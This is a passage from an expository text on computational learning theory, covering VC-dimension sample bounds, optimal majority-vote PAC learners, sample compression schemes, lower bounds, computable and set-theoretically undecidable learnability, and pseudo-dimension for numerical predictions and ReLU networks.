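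We can't simply put (em/d)^d in place of |H| in the union bound, because two rules that agree on the sample can have very different errors elsewhere. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by imagining a second sample of m examples, which the learner never sees:

1. Suppose a bad rule agrees with the first sample. On the second it makes more than εm mistakes on average, and it makes at least εm/2 with probability at least 1/2, provided m is at least a small multiple of 1/ε. The probability that a bad rule survives is therefore at most twice the probability that some rule makes no mistakes on the first sample and at least εm/2 on the second.
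2. We can draw all 2m examples first and then split them into two halves at random. Rules that label all 2m instances alike now make the same mistakes, so by the lemma there are at most (2em/d)^d cases.
3. In each case, all the mistakes, of which there are at least εm/2, have to fall in the second half. The probability of this is at most 2^(−εm/2).
4. By the union bound, a bad rule survives with probability at most 2·(2em/d)^d·2^(−εm/2).

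Setting this equal to δ gives a bound that Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, takes from Blumer and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that agrees with the sample has

error ≤ (2/m)(d·log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

A sample size of order (1/ε)(d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) is therefore enough for any algorithm that outputs a rule from the class consistent with the examples. For halfspaces on 100 inputs, where d is 101, the formula gives about 46,000 examples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. That is twenty times the figure for AND-rules, which are a special kind of halfspace, partly because the argument behind the formula is looser.

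### The extra logarithm

For some classes, a proper learner can't avoid the factor log(1/ε) multiplying d. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) cites a proof, and a small example shows why. Take 1,000 instances and the class of rules that label all but one of them yes, which has VC dimension 1. Suppose D is uniform over the 999 instances whose true label is yes, so the exception never appears in the sample. A proper learner must still choose an exception, and a wrong choice gives it an error of 1/999, just above ε = 0.001. It can't distinguish the true exception from other instances it hasn't seen, so it must see almost all of the 999, which takes about 10,800 examples for δ = 0.01.

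An improper learner can label every instance yes except those it has seen labelled no. About 4,600 examples are enough for this learner, whatever the distribution. A learner does better here by outputting a rule from outside the class, even though the target is known to be in it.

The lower bound for unrestricted learners is of order (1/ε)(d + log(1/δ)), without the extra factor, and for decades nobody knew whether a learner could match it for every class. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth came close in 1994 with a method that achieves (d/ε)·log(1/δ), which removes one logarithm but multiplies d by another. Warmuth conjectured that the method was optimal, but Aden-Ali and three co-authors showed in 2023 that it is not always optimal.

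### Optimal learning by majority vote

The learners that do match the lower bound train several consistent rules on different parts of the sample and take a majority vote. Hans Simon's work in 2015 supplied the main idea. Suppose a rule h₁ has error p, and we train a second rule h₂ on m new examples. About pm of these fall where h₁ is wrong, and h₂ labels them all correctly. Within that region h₂ has therefore learned from about pm examples, and its error there is at most of order (d/(pm))·log(pm/d). Multiplying by p, the probability that both rules are wrong on the same instance is of order

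(d/m)·log(pm/d).

If p is as large as the bound for consistent rules allows, this replaces log(m/d) with log log(m/d). If p is of order d/m, the logarithm is a constant.

Hanneke used this to remove the logarithm completely. His algorithm divides the sample into four parts and calls itself three times on the first part, each time adding a different two of the other three parts to the training data. Each call therefore leaves out one part that the other two calls use, so the argument about joint mistakes applies at every level of the recursion. With the final vote, the algorithm needs on the order of (1/ε)(d + log(1/δ)) examples for every class of finite VC dimension, which is optimal.

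Later work proved that much simpler learners are also optimal. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains each rule on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original sample. Larsen proved that bagging is optimal with about 18·ln(2m/δ) rules. In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved that three rules are enough if the learner cuts the sample into three equal blocks, trains one consistent rule on each and takes a majority vote. For 65,536 examples and δ = 0.01, Hanneke's algorithm trains 6,561 rules, bagging trains about 295 and the newest method trains three.

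A majority vote of three rules is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, so the proof has to bound how often two rules err together. Earlier work left a log log factor in the guarantee for this method. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy removed it by averaging over both training blocks at once. Rawal first found a long proof, and experiments with GPT-5.5 Pro then led to the short one they published.

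These results settle how the sample size grows, but the constants in the proofs are enormous. For the halfspaces on 100 inputs, the ordinary bound for consistent rules gives 46,000 examples, Hanneke's formula about 3.9 million, and the formula for three rules about 21 billion. Hanneke's guarantee beats the ordinary one only beyond 2^900 examples. The methods may well do much better than their proofs guarantee, and Hanneke names reducing the constants as the next goal.

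Voting adds little to the running time, because a learner with a fast consistent-hypothesis finder only has to run it three times. Hanneke also shows that any efficient PAC learner whose hypothesis class has VC dimension of order d can be turned into an efficient learner with the optimal sample size.

### When no rule fits perfectly

In the agnostic setting the number of examples grows as 1/ε², as it does for the test emails in the previous section, because the learner has to compare error frequencies. In the realizable setting it grows as 1/ε, because a single mistake eliminates a rule.

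For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality says that a single rule's sample error differs from its true error by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). By the union bound, ERM comes within ε of the best rule once

m = (2/ε²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)).

For AND-rules over 100 variables, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the agnostic bound is about 92,100 examples, compared with 2,290 in the realizable setting. Halving ε quadruples the agnostic bound, whereas it doubles the realizable one.

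For infinite classes, the VC dimension d again replaces ln|H|. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Waknine, 2026) gives order d/ε² as the sharp worst-case number of examples needed for every rule's sample error to be within ε of its true error, so ERM needs no extra logarithmic factor here. No learner, including one that uses voting, can improve on this order in the worst case.

### Learning as compression

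Occam algorithms compress the sample into a string of bits. In 1986, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proposed compressing it into a few of its own examples. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with axis-parallel rectangles in the plane. From any sample that such a rectangle labels correctly, the compression scheme keeps only the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive examples. The smallest rectangle containing these four also contains all the other positive examples. It lies inside the target rectangle, so it contains no negative ones.

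A sample compression scheme of size k generalizes this. A compressor keeps at most k of the examples and may add b extra bits, and a reconstructor turns these into a rule that labels the whole original sample correctly. Neither k nor b may depend on the sample size. *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings* (2024) gives the support vector machine as a classic example for halfspaces. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between positive and negative examples, and a few examples at the edge of the gap determine that boundary.

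Compression implies learnability by the same counting as before. Once we fix which k examples the compressor keeps and what the extra bits are, the reconstructed rule does not depend on the other m − k examples. A rule with error above ε agrees with all m − k of them with probability at most e^(−ε(m−k)), and we apply the union bound over the choices of examples and bits. With 1,000 examples, there are about 4.2·10^10 ways to keep at most four, so the rectangle learner has error at most 2.9% with probability 99%. The VC bound with d = 4 guarantees only that the error is at most 9.9%.

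Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every class of finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. In *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Floyd and Warmuth (1995) asked whether size proportional to d is enough. They constructed schemes of size d for maximum classes, which meet the Sauer–Shelah bound with equality on every finite set, and proved that large enough maximum classes have no smaller scheme. For other classes, boosting gave schemes that keep about d·log m of the m examples, so their size still grows with the sample. In *Proper PAC learning is compressing*, Moran and Yehudayoff gave every class of finite VC dimension a scheme whose size depends only on d, the first such result, but that size is exponential in d.

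Cai and colleagues reduced this in November 2026 to order d²·log²d examples and d·log²d extra bits. A team of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the result autonomously. In the scheme, the compressor and reconstructor share a fixed ordering of all the rules in the class. The compressor keeps a set W of instances, which divides the class into cells of rules that give W the same labels. The first rule in each cell is its representative. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most (|W| + 1)^d representatives, and the reconstructor can list them from W without any labels.

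The compressor then runs a procedure much like boosting. In each round it finds the example on which the representatives' weighted vote does worst, records it, and lowers the weight of the representatives that get it wrong. After on the order of d·log d rounds, a vote that gives each representative its average weight over the rounds labels the whole sample correctly. The reconstructor needs only the recorded examples to repeat these steps.

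The hard part is choosing W so that some weighting of the representatives puts at most a quarter of its weight on the wrong label at every instance in the sample. Cai and colleagues add instances to W in batches of order d·log d, each of which raises the entropy of the weight's distribution over the cells by a fixed amount. The entropy can't exceed d·log₂(|W| + 1), so there are at most order d·log d of these batches. If W is still incomplete, a final batch of order d²·log²d instances completes it. Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme also reconstructs a vote, but its list of voters can be exponentially long in d.

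Whether every class has a compression scheme of size proportional to d remains open. In March, Li (2026) announced a scheme of size d for every class of finite functions in *Labeled Compression Schemes for Concept Classes of Finite Functions*, but Cai and colleagues still treat the linear bound as unproved, as does Chernikov (2026) in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, which appeared after their result. No class of yes/no rules is known to need more than d labelled examples. *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings* rules out, in general, the natural approach of enlarging a class to a maximum class and using Floyd and Warmuth's scheme there, because for some classes the enlarged class must have VC dimension exponential in d.

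Chernikov proves that every class of finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose reconstructor always returns a rule from the class, which a majority vote need not be. The size of these schemes is exponential in d. Majority votes have a better sample-size guarantee than the new compression schemes of Cai and colleagues, whose guarantee grows roughly as d²/ε. Cai and colleagues also set no limit on the time needed to compress or reconstruct, so their theorem does not provide an efficient learner.

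## Classes that cannot be learned from any feasible number of examples

Learning a class of VC dimension d takes at least on the order of (1/ε)(d + log(1/δ)) examples, even with unlimited computing power. A class therefore cannot be learned efficiently if d is infinite or grows exponentially with n. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption about P and NP.

### Guessing the labels of unseen instances

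Take d instances that the class shatters, let D give each of them probability 1/d, and toss a fair coin for each one to decide its true label. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a rule with these labels however the coins land. A learner with m examples sees at most m of the d instances. The tosses are independent, so the labels in the sample carry no information about the other instances, and any prediction for an unseen instance is wrong with probability 1/2. The learner's error therefore averages at least

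(d − m)/(2d).

If the sample covers half the instances, the learner's expected error, averaged over all 2^d possible targets, is 1/4. At least one target therefore gives the learner an expected error of at least 1/4. This is the no-free-lunch argument. Averaged over all labellings, a sophisticated learner does no better on unseen instances than one that guesses.

A PAC learner's error exceeds ε with probability at most δ, so its expected error is at most ε(1 − δ) + δ. Comparing the two expressions, Blumer and colleagues obtained

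m ≥ d(1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ)).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a learner needs at least 0.88d examples.

This bound never exceeds d, however small ε is, because all the instances are equally likely. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1989) adds a factor of 1/ε by making all but one of the instances rare. The proof uses d + 1 shattered instances. One has probability 1 − 8ε and a known label, and the other d share the remaining 8ε equally and get random labels.

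1. Suppose the learner draws m = d/(32ε) examples. On average d/4 of them are rare instances. By a standard tail bound, the number reaches d/2 with probability at most e^(−d/12), which is at most 0.921.
2. With probability at least 0.079, then, the learner misses at least half of the rare instances. It mislabels half of those on average, which is d/4 instances with probability 8ε/d each, so its average error is at least 2ε.
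3. The error can't exceed 8ε if the learner labels the common instance correctly. A quantity that averages at least 2ε and never exceeds 8ε must be above ε with probability at least 1/7.
4. The learner therefore misses its error target with probability at least 0.079/7, or about 0.011, which is more than 0.01.

Hence, for ε ≤ 1/8, δ ≤ 1/100 and a VC dimension of at least 2, every learner needs at least

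m ≥ (VC dimension − 1)/(32ε)

examples. For halfspaces on 100 inputs with ε = 0.001, this is 3,125. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues made no serious attempt to find the best constant, and Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved it by a factor of 8/3, which turns the 32 into 12.

The bound implies that no class of infinite VC dimension is PAC learnable. Suppose a learner uses a million examples to reach ε = 1/8 and δ = 1/100. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters some set of five million instances, and on that set the bound requires 1.25 million examples. The same argument applies to any other sample size. The distribution on which the learner fails can depend on the sample size because the definition of PAC learning fixes m before D.

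Blumer and colleagues point out a large gap in the number of examples that classes need. In the realizable setting, either a class needs at most order (1/ε)·log(1/(εδ)) examples, with a constant that depends on the class, or no finite number is enough. No class needs, say, 2^(1/ε) examples.

### Three classes of infinite VC dimension

The rules "sin(ax) > 0" on the real line have infinite VC dimension because, for every d, they can produce any labelling of the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, 1/2^d. Given a labelling, let N be 1 plus the sum of 2^i over every i for which the point 1/2^i is labelled no, and set a = πN. At the point 1/2^i, the rule then computes sin(πN/2^i). When t is positive and not a whole number, sin(πt) is positive exactly when the whole part of t is even. N is odd, so N/2^i is never whole, and its whole part is even exactly when the 2^i digit of N in binary is 0, which happens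 exactly when the point is labelled yes. For the labels yes, no, yes, N is 1 + 4 = 5, and the three sines are 1, −0.71 and 0.92.

A single real number *a* can therefore store any number of labels in its digits, but only with unlimited precision. If *a* has to fit in 64 bits, there are at most 2^64 rules and the VC dimension is at most 64. The counting bound then shows that 980 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

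Convex polygons with any number of corners also have infinite VC dimension. If some of d points on a circle are labelled yes, the polygon with corners at those points contains them and none of the others (for one or two points, a very thin triangle works). If we limit the polygon to s sides, the VC dimension is 2s + 1. Among 2s + 1 points on a circle, the ones labelled no form at most s runs, and one side can cut off each run. With 2s + 2 points, labelling every other one yes leaves s + 1 runs, more than s sides can cut off. If the 2s + 2 points are not the corners of a convex polygon, some point lies inside the convex hull of the others, so no convex polygon can contain all the others and exclude it.

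A finite union of intervals on the real line can produce any labelling of any finite set of points by covering each yes point with its own tiny interval. Unions of at most s intervals have VC dimension 2s, because 2s + 1 points with alternating labels that start and end with yes need s + 1 intervals.

### Finite, but growing too fast

Every class on n-bit instances is finite, so its VC dimension is finite. But an efficient learner may use only polynomially many examples, so the VC dimension of an efficiently learnable class must grow at most polynomially with n. The table gives a shattered set for each of six classes and the number of examples that the bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues then requires at n = 100 and ε = 0.01.

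| Class | Shattered set | Size at n = 20 | Size at n = 100 | Examples required at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND-rules | strings with exactly one 0 | 20 | 100 | 310 |
| Halfspaces | the all-0 string and strings with exactly one 1 | 21 | 101 | 313 |
| Symmetric functions (the label depends only on the number of 1s) | one string for each number of 1s | 21 | 101 | 313 |
| 3-DNF (an OR of terms with at most three literals each) | strings with exactly three 1s | 1,140 | 161,700 | 505,000 |
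| Monotone functions | strings with n/2 1s | 184,756 | 1.0·10^29 | 3.2·10^29 |
| All functions | all strings | 1,048,576 | 1.3·10^30 | 4.0·10^30 |

For AND-rules, the lower bound and the counting bound are both of order n/ε, so a learner that finds a consistent AND-rule uses the fewest possible examples, up to a constant factor.

As in the earlier example with n = 100, a monotone function can label the middle layer, the strings with exactly n/2 ones, in any way, so monotone functions shatter this set. They shatter no larger set. If switching some 0s to 1s turns one string into another, a monotone function can't label the first yes and the second no. A shattered set therefore contains no such pair, and by Sperner's theorem the middle layer is the largest set without one.

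At n = 20, the random-labelling bound is already about 163,000 examples for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. At n = 100, a machine that read 10^18 examples per second would need about 10,000 years just to read the number of examples in the table. Neither monotone functions nor the class of all functions is efficiently PAC learnable, although monotone functions are weakly learnable under the uniform distribution.

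For n-bit instances, counting the rules in a class reliably shows whether it can be learned from a feasible number of examples. A class of VC dimension d contains at least 2^d rules and, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, at most 2^(nd) + 1. As Blumer and colleagues note, the logarithm of the number of rules is therefore polynomial in n exactly when the VC dimension is.

### Finite VC dimension but no algorithm

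The theorem that finite VC dimension is enough for learning only requires a learner to exist as a mathematical function. Blumer and colleagues put the rules of the class in some order and take the first one consistent with the examples, whether or not anyone can compute it. *On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) also requires the learner to be an algorithm that outputs a program for evaluating the rule, but sets no time limit. The instances are the natural numbers, because on a finite set a lookup table can store everything the learner needs.

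One example uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. For each i, the class contains a rule that labels 2i yes, labels 2i + 1 yes if program number i halts when given its own number, and labels everything else no. Suppose a proper learner's sample contains only the number 2i, labelled yes. Rule i is the only rule in the class that labels 2i yes, so the learner must output it. Evaluating that output on 2i + 1 then shows whether program i halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so the class has no proper computable learner. An improper learner can succeed by picking the best rule among all those with at most two yes labels.

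Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Open Problem*, asked whether some class of finite VC dimension, with an algorithm for checking which rules belong to it, cannot be learned even by improper computable learners. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, proved that such a class exists. The proof starts by supposing that a computable learner succeeds with m examples at some small fixed ε and δ. Given any 2m numbers, an algorithm can go through all their labellings, run the learner on every possible sample of size m, and calculate how often it fails. By the no-free-lunch argument, the learner fails too often on at least one labelling. No rule in the class produces that labelling, or the learner would have succeeded. The algorithm is therefore a witness, meaning that it takes any set of 2m numbers and outputs a labelling the class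 cannot produce.

Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Find a witness or shatter*, constructed a class that has no witness:

1. List all pairs of a program and a number k, and give each pair its own block of k even numbers.
2. Run each program on its block. If it halts and outputs a labelling of the block, add a rule to the class that gives the block exactly that labelling.
3. Let this rule also label one odd number yes, chosen to encode the pair and the number of steps the program took. It labels everything else no.

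Every candidate witness is on the list, and on its own block it outputs a labelling that the class does produce, so no witness exists and no algorithm learns the class. The class still has VC dimension 1. Shattering two numbers would take two rules that both label the first number yes but label the second differently, and no two rules in this class label the same number yes. We can check whether a rule belongs to the class by running the program for only the number of steps encoded in the odd number.

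This failure depends on the agnostic setting, where labels may be wrong. In the realizable setting, some rule in the class fits all the labels, so a yes in a block proves that the block's program halts, and the learner can run it and output the rule. If the yes may be wrong, the program may never halt, and the learner could wait forever. Sterkenburg notes that finite VC dimension is enough in the realizable setting whenever an algorithm can list the rules of the class.

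Delle Rose and colleagues also proved that a witness is sufficient for a computable learner to exist. Suppose the witness works on sets of k + 1 numbers. The learner lists all labellings of the numbers up to the largest one in its sample, discards those that contain a forbidden pattern, and picks the one with the fewest mistakes on the sample. It labels all larger numbers "no". The rules it can output have VC dimension at most k + 1, so their sample errors are close to their true errors once the sample is large enough. Delle Rose and colleagues call the smallest k for which a witness exists the effective VC dimension, and a class has a computable learner exactly when this dimension is finite.

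The conditions for proper learners are stricter. Sterkenburg showed that a class has a proper computable learner with a computable bound on its sample size exactly when its VC dimension is finite and some algorithm carries out ERM over the class. Delle Rose and colleagues found a class that has proper computable learners, none of which has a computable bound on its sample size. For continuous instances, *On computable learning of continuous features* (2021) constructs a PAC learnable class with no proper computable learner whose sample size is computable.

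### A learning problem that set theory leaves open

Agarwal and colleagues studied computable learners partly because of a result about a more general kind of learning. In *Learnability can be undecidable*, Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues (2019) considered the problem of choosing the advertisement that appeals to the most visitors to a website. Each advertisement appeals to a known set of visitors, but the distribution of visitors is unknown. In the abstract version, visitors are points of the interval [0, 1], the distribution puts all its probability on finitely many points, and the learner must output a finite set of points. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 2/3, its set has probability at least 2/3. A single sample size must again work for every distribution.

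The learner cannot just output its sample, because the distribution may be uniform over a trillion points. If the points were natural numbers, three examples would be enough, because the learner could output every number up to the largest in the sample. This set has probability below 2/3 only if all three examples fall in an initial stretch of the numbers with total probability below 2/3, and the chance of that is less than (2/3)³, or about 0.30.

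In [0, 1], infinitely many points lie below any positive number, so the learner needs a different ordering. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If it is true, we can order [0, 1] so that only countably many points come before any given one. The learner finds the sample point that comes last in this ordering and numbers the points before it 1, 2, 3 and so on. It then outputs that last point and every point numbered up to the largest number that appears in the sample. This takes a somewhat larger sample, but the size is still fixed. Each additional size of infinity between the natural numbers and the reals adds one more step of this kind. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a learner exists exactly when there are only finitely many such sizes. If the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are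 consistent, they neither prove nor refute that the number of sizes is finite.

No quantity like the VC dimension can therefore determine learnability in this general model. Finitely many instances and rules are enough to show that a class has VC dimension at least d, and whether such instances and rules exist does not depend on how many sizes of infinity there are.

The orderings come from the axiom of choice, which implies that they exist but gives no way to compute them. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, proved that no learner for this problem is Borel measurable, a mild condition that practically every explicitly defined function satisfies. He concludes that the problem is impossible, not undecidable. This objection seems decisive for anyone interested in algorithms, since no usable learner exists whatever the answer to the set-theoretic question. Ben-David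 and colleagues themselves blame the definition of learnability, which asks for a function and not an algorithm. In *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, a commentary on their paper, Reyzin warns that the result may have no practical importance because the model is new.

Some questions about ordinary PAC learning are also undecidable. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) constructs, for any sufficiently strong formal system, a class whose VC dimension is finite exactly when the system is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, the class built from it is PAC learnable, but ZFC cannot prove this because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove its own consistency. Sterkenburg argues that this is a milder kind of undecidability because the question concerns only natural numbers. Most scholars in the foundations of mathematics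 believe such questions have definite answers, but they disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has one.

### Letting the sample size depend on the target

Finite unions of intervals are not PAC learnable, yet a simple program learns them well. It sorts the examples and covers each run of consecutive positive examples with one interval, so it never uses more intervals than the target does. For a target with s intervals, Blumer and colleagues showed that

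m = max((4/ε)·log₂(2/δ), (16s/ε)·log₂(13/ε))

examples are enough. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 7,700 for three intervals and 77,000 for thirty. Convex polygons are similar, because an algorithm can find a consistent polygon with the fewest sides in time of order m·log m.

In non-uniform learning, the sample size may depend on the target as well as on ε and δ, but the same size must suffice for every distribution. The usual method divides the class into parts C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, each of finite VC dimension, and allots part C_s a failure probability of δ/2^s. The error bounds for all the parts then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner picks the rule with the lowest bound. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook shows that non-uniform learning is possible exactly when such a division exists.

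The main loss is that nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough. After each batch, the learner can still calculate the error bound for the number of intervals in its current rule and stop once the bound falls below ε, though δ then has to cover all the batches. But a user who pays for labelled examples gets no upper limit on the cost, and for every sample size the learner fails on some union of intervals. The guarantee also depends on how the designer divides the class, since targets in later parts need more examples.

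Some classes have no suitable division. The sine rules can label the infinite set 1, 4, 16, 64, … in every possible way. The values of a that give the right label at one of these points form intervals, and each contains a whole interval of values that also give the right label at the next point. We can therefore choose nested intervals, one for each point, and some value of a lies in all of them. Suppose we could divide the sine rules into parts C₁, C₂, C₃, …, each of finite VC dimension. We could then cut the infinite set into consecutive blocks, with block s larger than the VC dimension of C_s, so each C_s would fail to produce some labelling of its block. Some sine rule produces all these missing labellings, so it can't belong to any of the parts. If a must be rational, there are only countably many rules, so each can be a part by itself and non-uniform learning is possible.

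Efficient PAC learning similarly lets the sample size grow polynomially with the size of the target. This helps with monotone functions that have short formulas. There are at most 2^100 monotone DNF formulas with five terms on 20 bits, so about 1,500 examples are enough to learn one of them for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, if we ignore computing time. But a monotone function that labels the middle layer at random has about 92,000 terms, one for each string in the layer that it labels positive. For that many terms, the same calculation gives more than 25 million examples, although there are only 1,048,576 instances.

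## When low pseudo-dimension is enough for numerical predictions

VC dimension applies only to yes/no labels, but many learners predict numbers. A mail program might estimate how many minutes each message will take to answer. Its hypothesis class is a set F of real-valued functions, and each example is a pair (x, y) whose label y is a number. A loss such as |f(x) − y| or (f(x) − y)² replaces the count of mistakes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a function whose expected loss is within ε of the smallest in F. The problem is usually agnostic, because two messages with the same features can take different times to answer.

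David Pollard defined the pseudo-dimension in 1984, and David Haussler used it in 1992 to extend PAC learning to numerical predictions. Under a few conditions, a low pseudo-dimension keeps the number of examples needed low, but the computing time can still be high, even for a single unit of a neural network.

### From numbers to above and below

A function f is above the threshold r_i at an instance x_i if f(x_i) > r_i, and below it otherwise. A class F pseudo-shatters m instances if, for some choice of one threshold per instance, its functions produce all 2^m patterns of above and below. The pseudo-dimension of F is the size of the largest set that F pseudo-shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

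Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, work this out for the lines ax + b. They take the instances 1 and 2 and set both thresholds to 0:

| Pattern | Line | Values at 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| above, above | x | 1, 2 |
| above, below | −x + 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| below, above | x − 1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| below, below | −x | −1, −2 |

Answering times are never negative, so thresholds of 0 would be useless for them. But adding 10 to all four lines and both thresholds makes the values positive without changing the patterns.

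Lines cannot pseudo-shatter three instances. If they could, some line f would be above the thresholds at the outer two instances and below the threshold at the middle one, and some line g would do the opposite. Then g − f would be negative at the outer two instances and positive at the middle one, which is impossible because g − f is also a line. The pseudo-dimension of lines is therefore 2.

The pseudo-dimension of a class F equals the VC dimension of the regions under the graphs of its functions. A point (x, r) lies under the graph of f exactly when f(x) > r, so pseudo-shattering the instances x_i with thresholds r_i means shattering the points (x_i, r_i) with these regions. No shattered set contains two points with the same x, since any region that contains the higher one also contains the lower one. Anthony and Bartlett (*Neural Network Learning*, 2009) use this equality to extend VC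 bounds to networks with numerical output, by adding an input for r and a final unit that compares the network's output with r.

Affine functions of n variables, which are weighted sums plus a constant, have pseudo-dimension n + 1. With thresholds of 0, they pseudo-shatter the same n + 1 points that halfspaces shatter. For the upper bound, take any n + 2 instances and thresholds. An affine function has only n + 1 coefficients, so its values at these instances satisfy an equation

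c₁f(x₁) + … + c_{n+2}f(x_{n+2}) = 0,

with the same numbers c_i for every f and at least one c_i positive. The sum of c_i(f(x_i) − r_i) is then also the same for every f. A function that is above exactly where c_i is positive would make this sum positive, and one that is above exactly where c_i is negative would make it zero or negative. The class therefore cannot produce both patterns.

A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block of neural networks, outputs max(0, w·x + b), where w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs. For any threshold r ≥ 0, the output exceeds r exactly when w·x + b does. Negative thresholds can't be used in shattering, because the output always exceeds them. A single ReLU with n inputs therefore has pseudo-dimension at most n + 1.

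### Networks of ReLUs

The pseudo-dimension of a deep network can be much larger than its number of weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a network with W weights and L layers has pseudo-dimension at most of order W·L·log W. It also constructs networks that reach order W·L·log(W/L) for almost every combination of W and L. With a million weights and ten layers, these expressions are about 200 million and 170 million, ignoring constant factors.

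Their construction stores many labels in the binary digits of each weight, like the sine rules of the previous section. An input (j, i) makes the network select weight number j and output its i-th digit. A sine function can read a digit at any depth in one step, but a ReLU network needs more layers to reach later digits, which keeps its pseudo-dimension finite. If each unit outputs only 0 or 1, the pseudo-dimension is of order W·log W regardless of the network's depth. *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) shows that adding enough linear units to such a network restores the ReLU rate. The 2017 bounds are still standard, and *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions* (2026) uses them to show how large a network must be to approximate smooth functions.

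### The number of examples

Suppose the functions in F take values in [0, B] and F has pseudo-dimension d. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function's average on the sample is within ε of its expected value once the sample size is of order

(B²/ε²)(d·ln(B/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

The proof resembles the one for yes/no rules. Functions in F may take infinitely many different values on a sample, so the proof treats two functions as one if they differ by at most ε at every sample point. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) gives a bound showing that about (2eBm/ε)^d functions are then enough to represent the class on m instances. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then work as they do for a finite class. This count produces the factor ln(B/ε), which a finer argument removes by grouping the functions at many scales at once. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific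 Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) states the sharper sample-size bound, which is of order (B²/ε²)(d + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose the mail program predicts with affine functions of ten features, cut off at 0 and 60 minutes. Affine functions of ten features have pseudo-dimension 11, and the cutoffs do not raise it, so d is at most 11. For ε = 3 minutes and δ = 0.01, the first formula gives about 15,000 messages and the sharper one about 6,200, each times a constant.

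ERM needs accurate averages of the losses, but the theorem is stated for averages of the predictions. This makes little difference for the loss |f(x) − y|, because changing a prediction by ε changes the loss by at most ε, so the same representatives work. The squared loss can change by up to 2Bε and can be as large as B², so it needs more examples when B is large.

### When the conditions do not hold

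The theorem assumes independent examples, a bounded range and a loss that does not jump. If any one of these assumptions does not hold, ERM can fail on a class of pseudo-dimension 1. The simplest such class is the set of constant functions, each of which predicts the same number c for every instance. Its pseudo-dimension is 1 because no c can be both below the smaller of two thresholds and above the larger.

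Suppose the source draws a label once, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and repeats it m times. With the squared loss, ERM predicts the repeated value and has an expected loss of 1/2 on a fresh draw, however large m is, while always predicting 1/2 has an expected loss of 1/4. Real data are rarely this dependent, though a thousand messages from one long thread come close. If the dependence between examples fades quickly over time, similar bounds hold with a smaller effective sample size.

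To see why the range of the labels matters, suppose an insurer wants to predict the average claim per policy. One policy in 100,000 leads to a claim of $10 million and the rest lead to none, so the average is $100. In 99% of samples of 1,000 policies there is no claim, and ERM then predicts 0. A sample of a million policies would do much better, but if the claim is a thousand times rarer and a thousand times larger, that sample fails in the same way. The labels don't need a strict bound if large values are as rare as under a normal distribution, because the learner can then cut the labels off at a level that grows only with the square root of ln m, and lose little.

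The third condition limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction. Without it, learning can fail even when the pseudo-dimension is low and the loss is always 0 or 1. For example, the predictions ax, for positive a and x, have pseudo-dimension 1 because increasing a increases all of them. Suppose the labels are yes and no, and a prediction counts as a yes when ax/π, rounded down, is even. The learner then has to find a rule of the form sin(ax) > 0. These rules have infinite VC dimension, so no learner succeeds.

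Efficiency requires one more condition, which is that some algorithm carries out ERM, at least approximately, in polynomial time.

### Fitting a single ReLU

ERM can be hard even for one ReLU. Given m points in n dimensions with numerical labels, the task is to choose weights w that minimize the average of (max(0, w·x) − y)². Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, state the theorem as follows. The problem is NP-hard, and it is also NP-hard to find weights whose error is within a factor of

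(nm)^(1/poly(log log(nm)))

of the smallest possible. This factor grows faster than any power of log(nm).

The difficulty comes from labels that no ReLU fits exactly. If some ReLU fits all the data, its weights w satisfy w·x = y wherever y is positive and w·x ≤ 0 wherever y is 0. These conditions are linear, so linear programming can find such weights in polynomial time.

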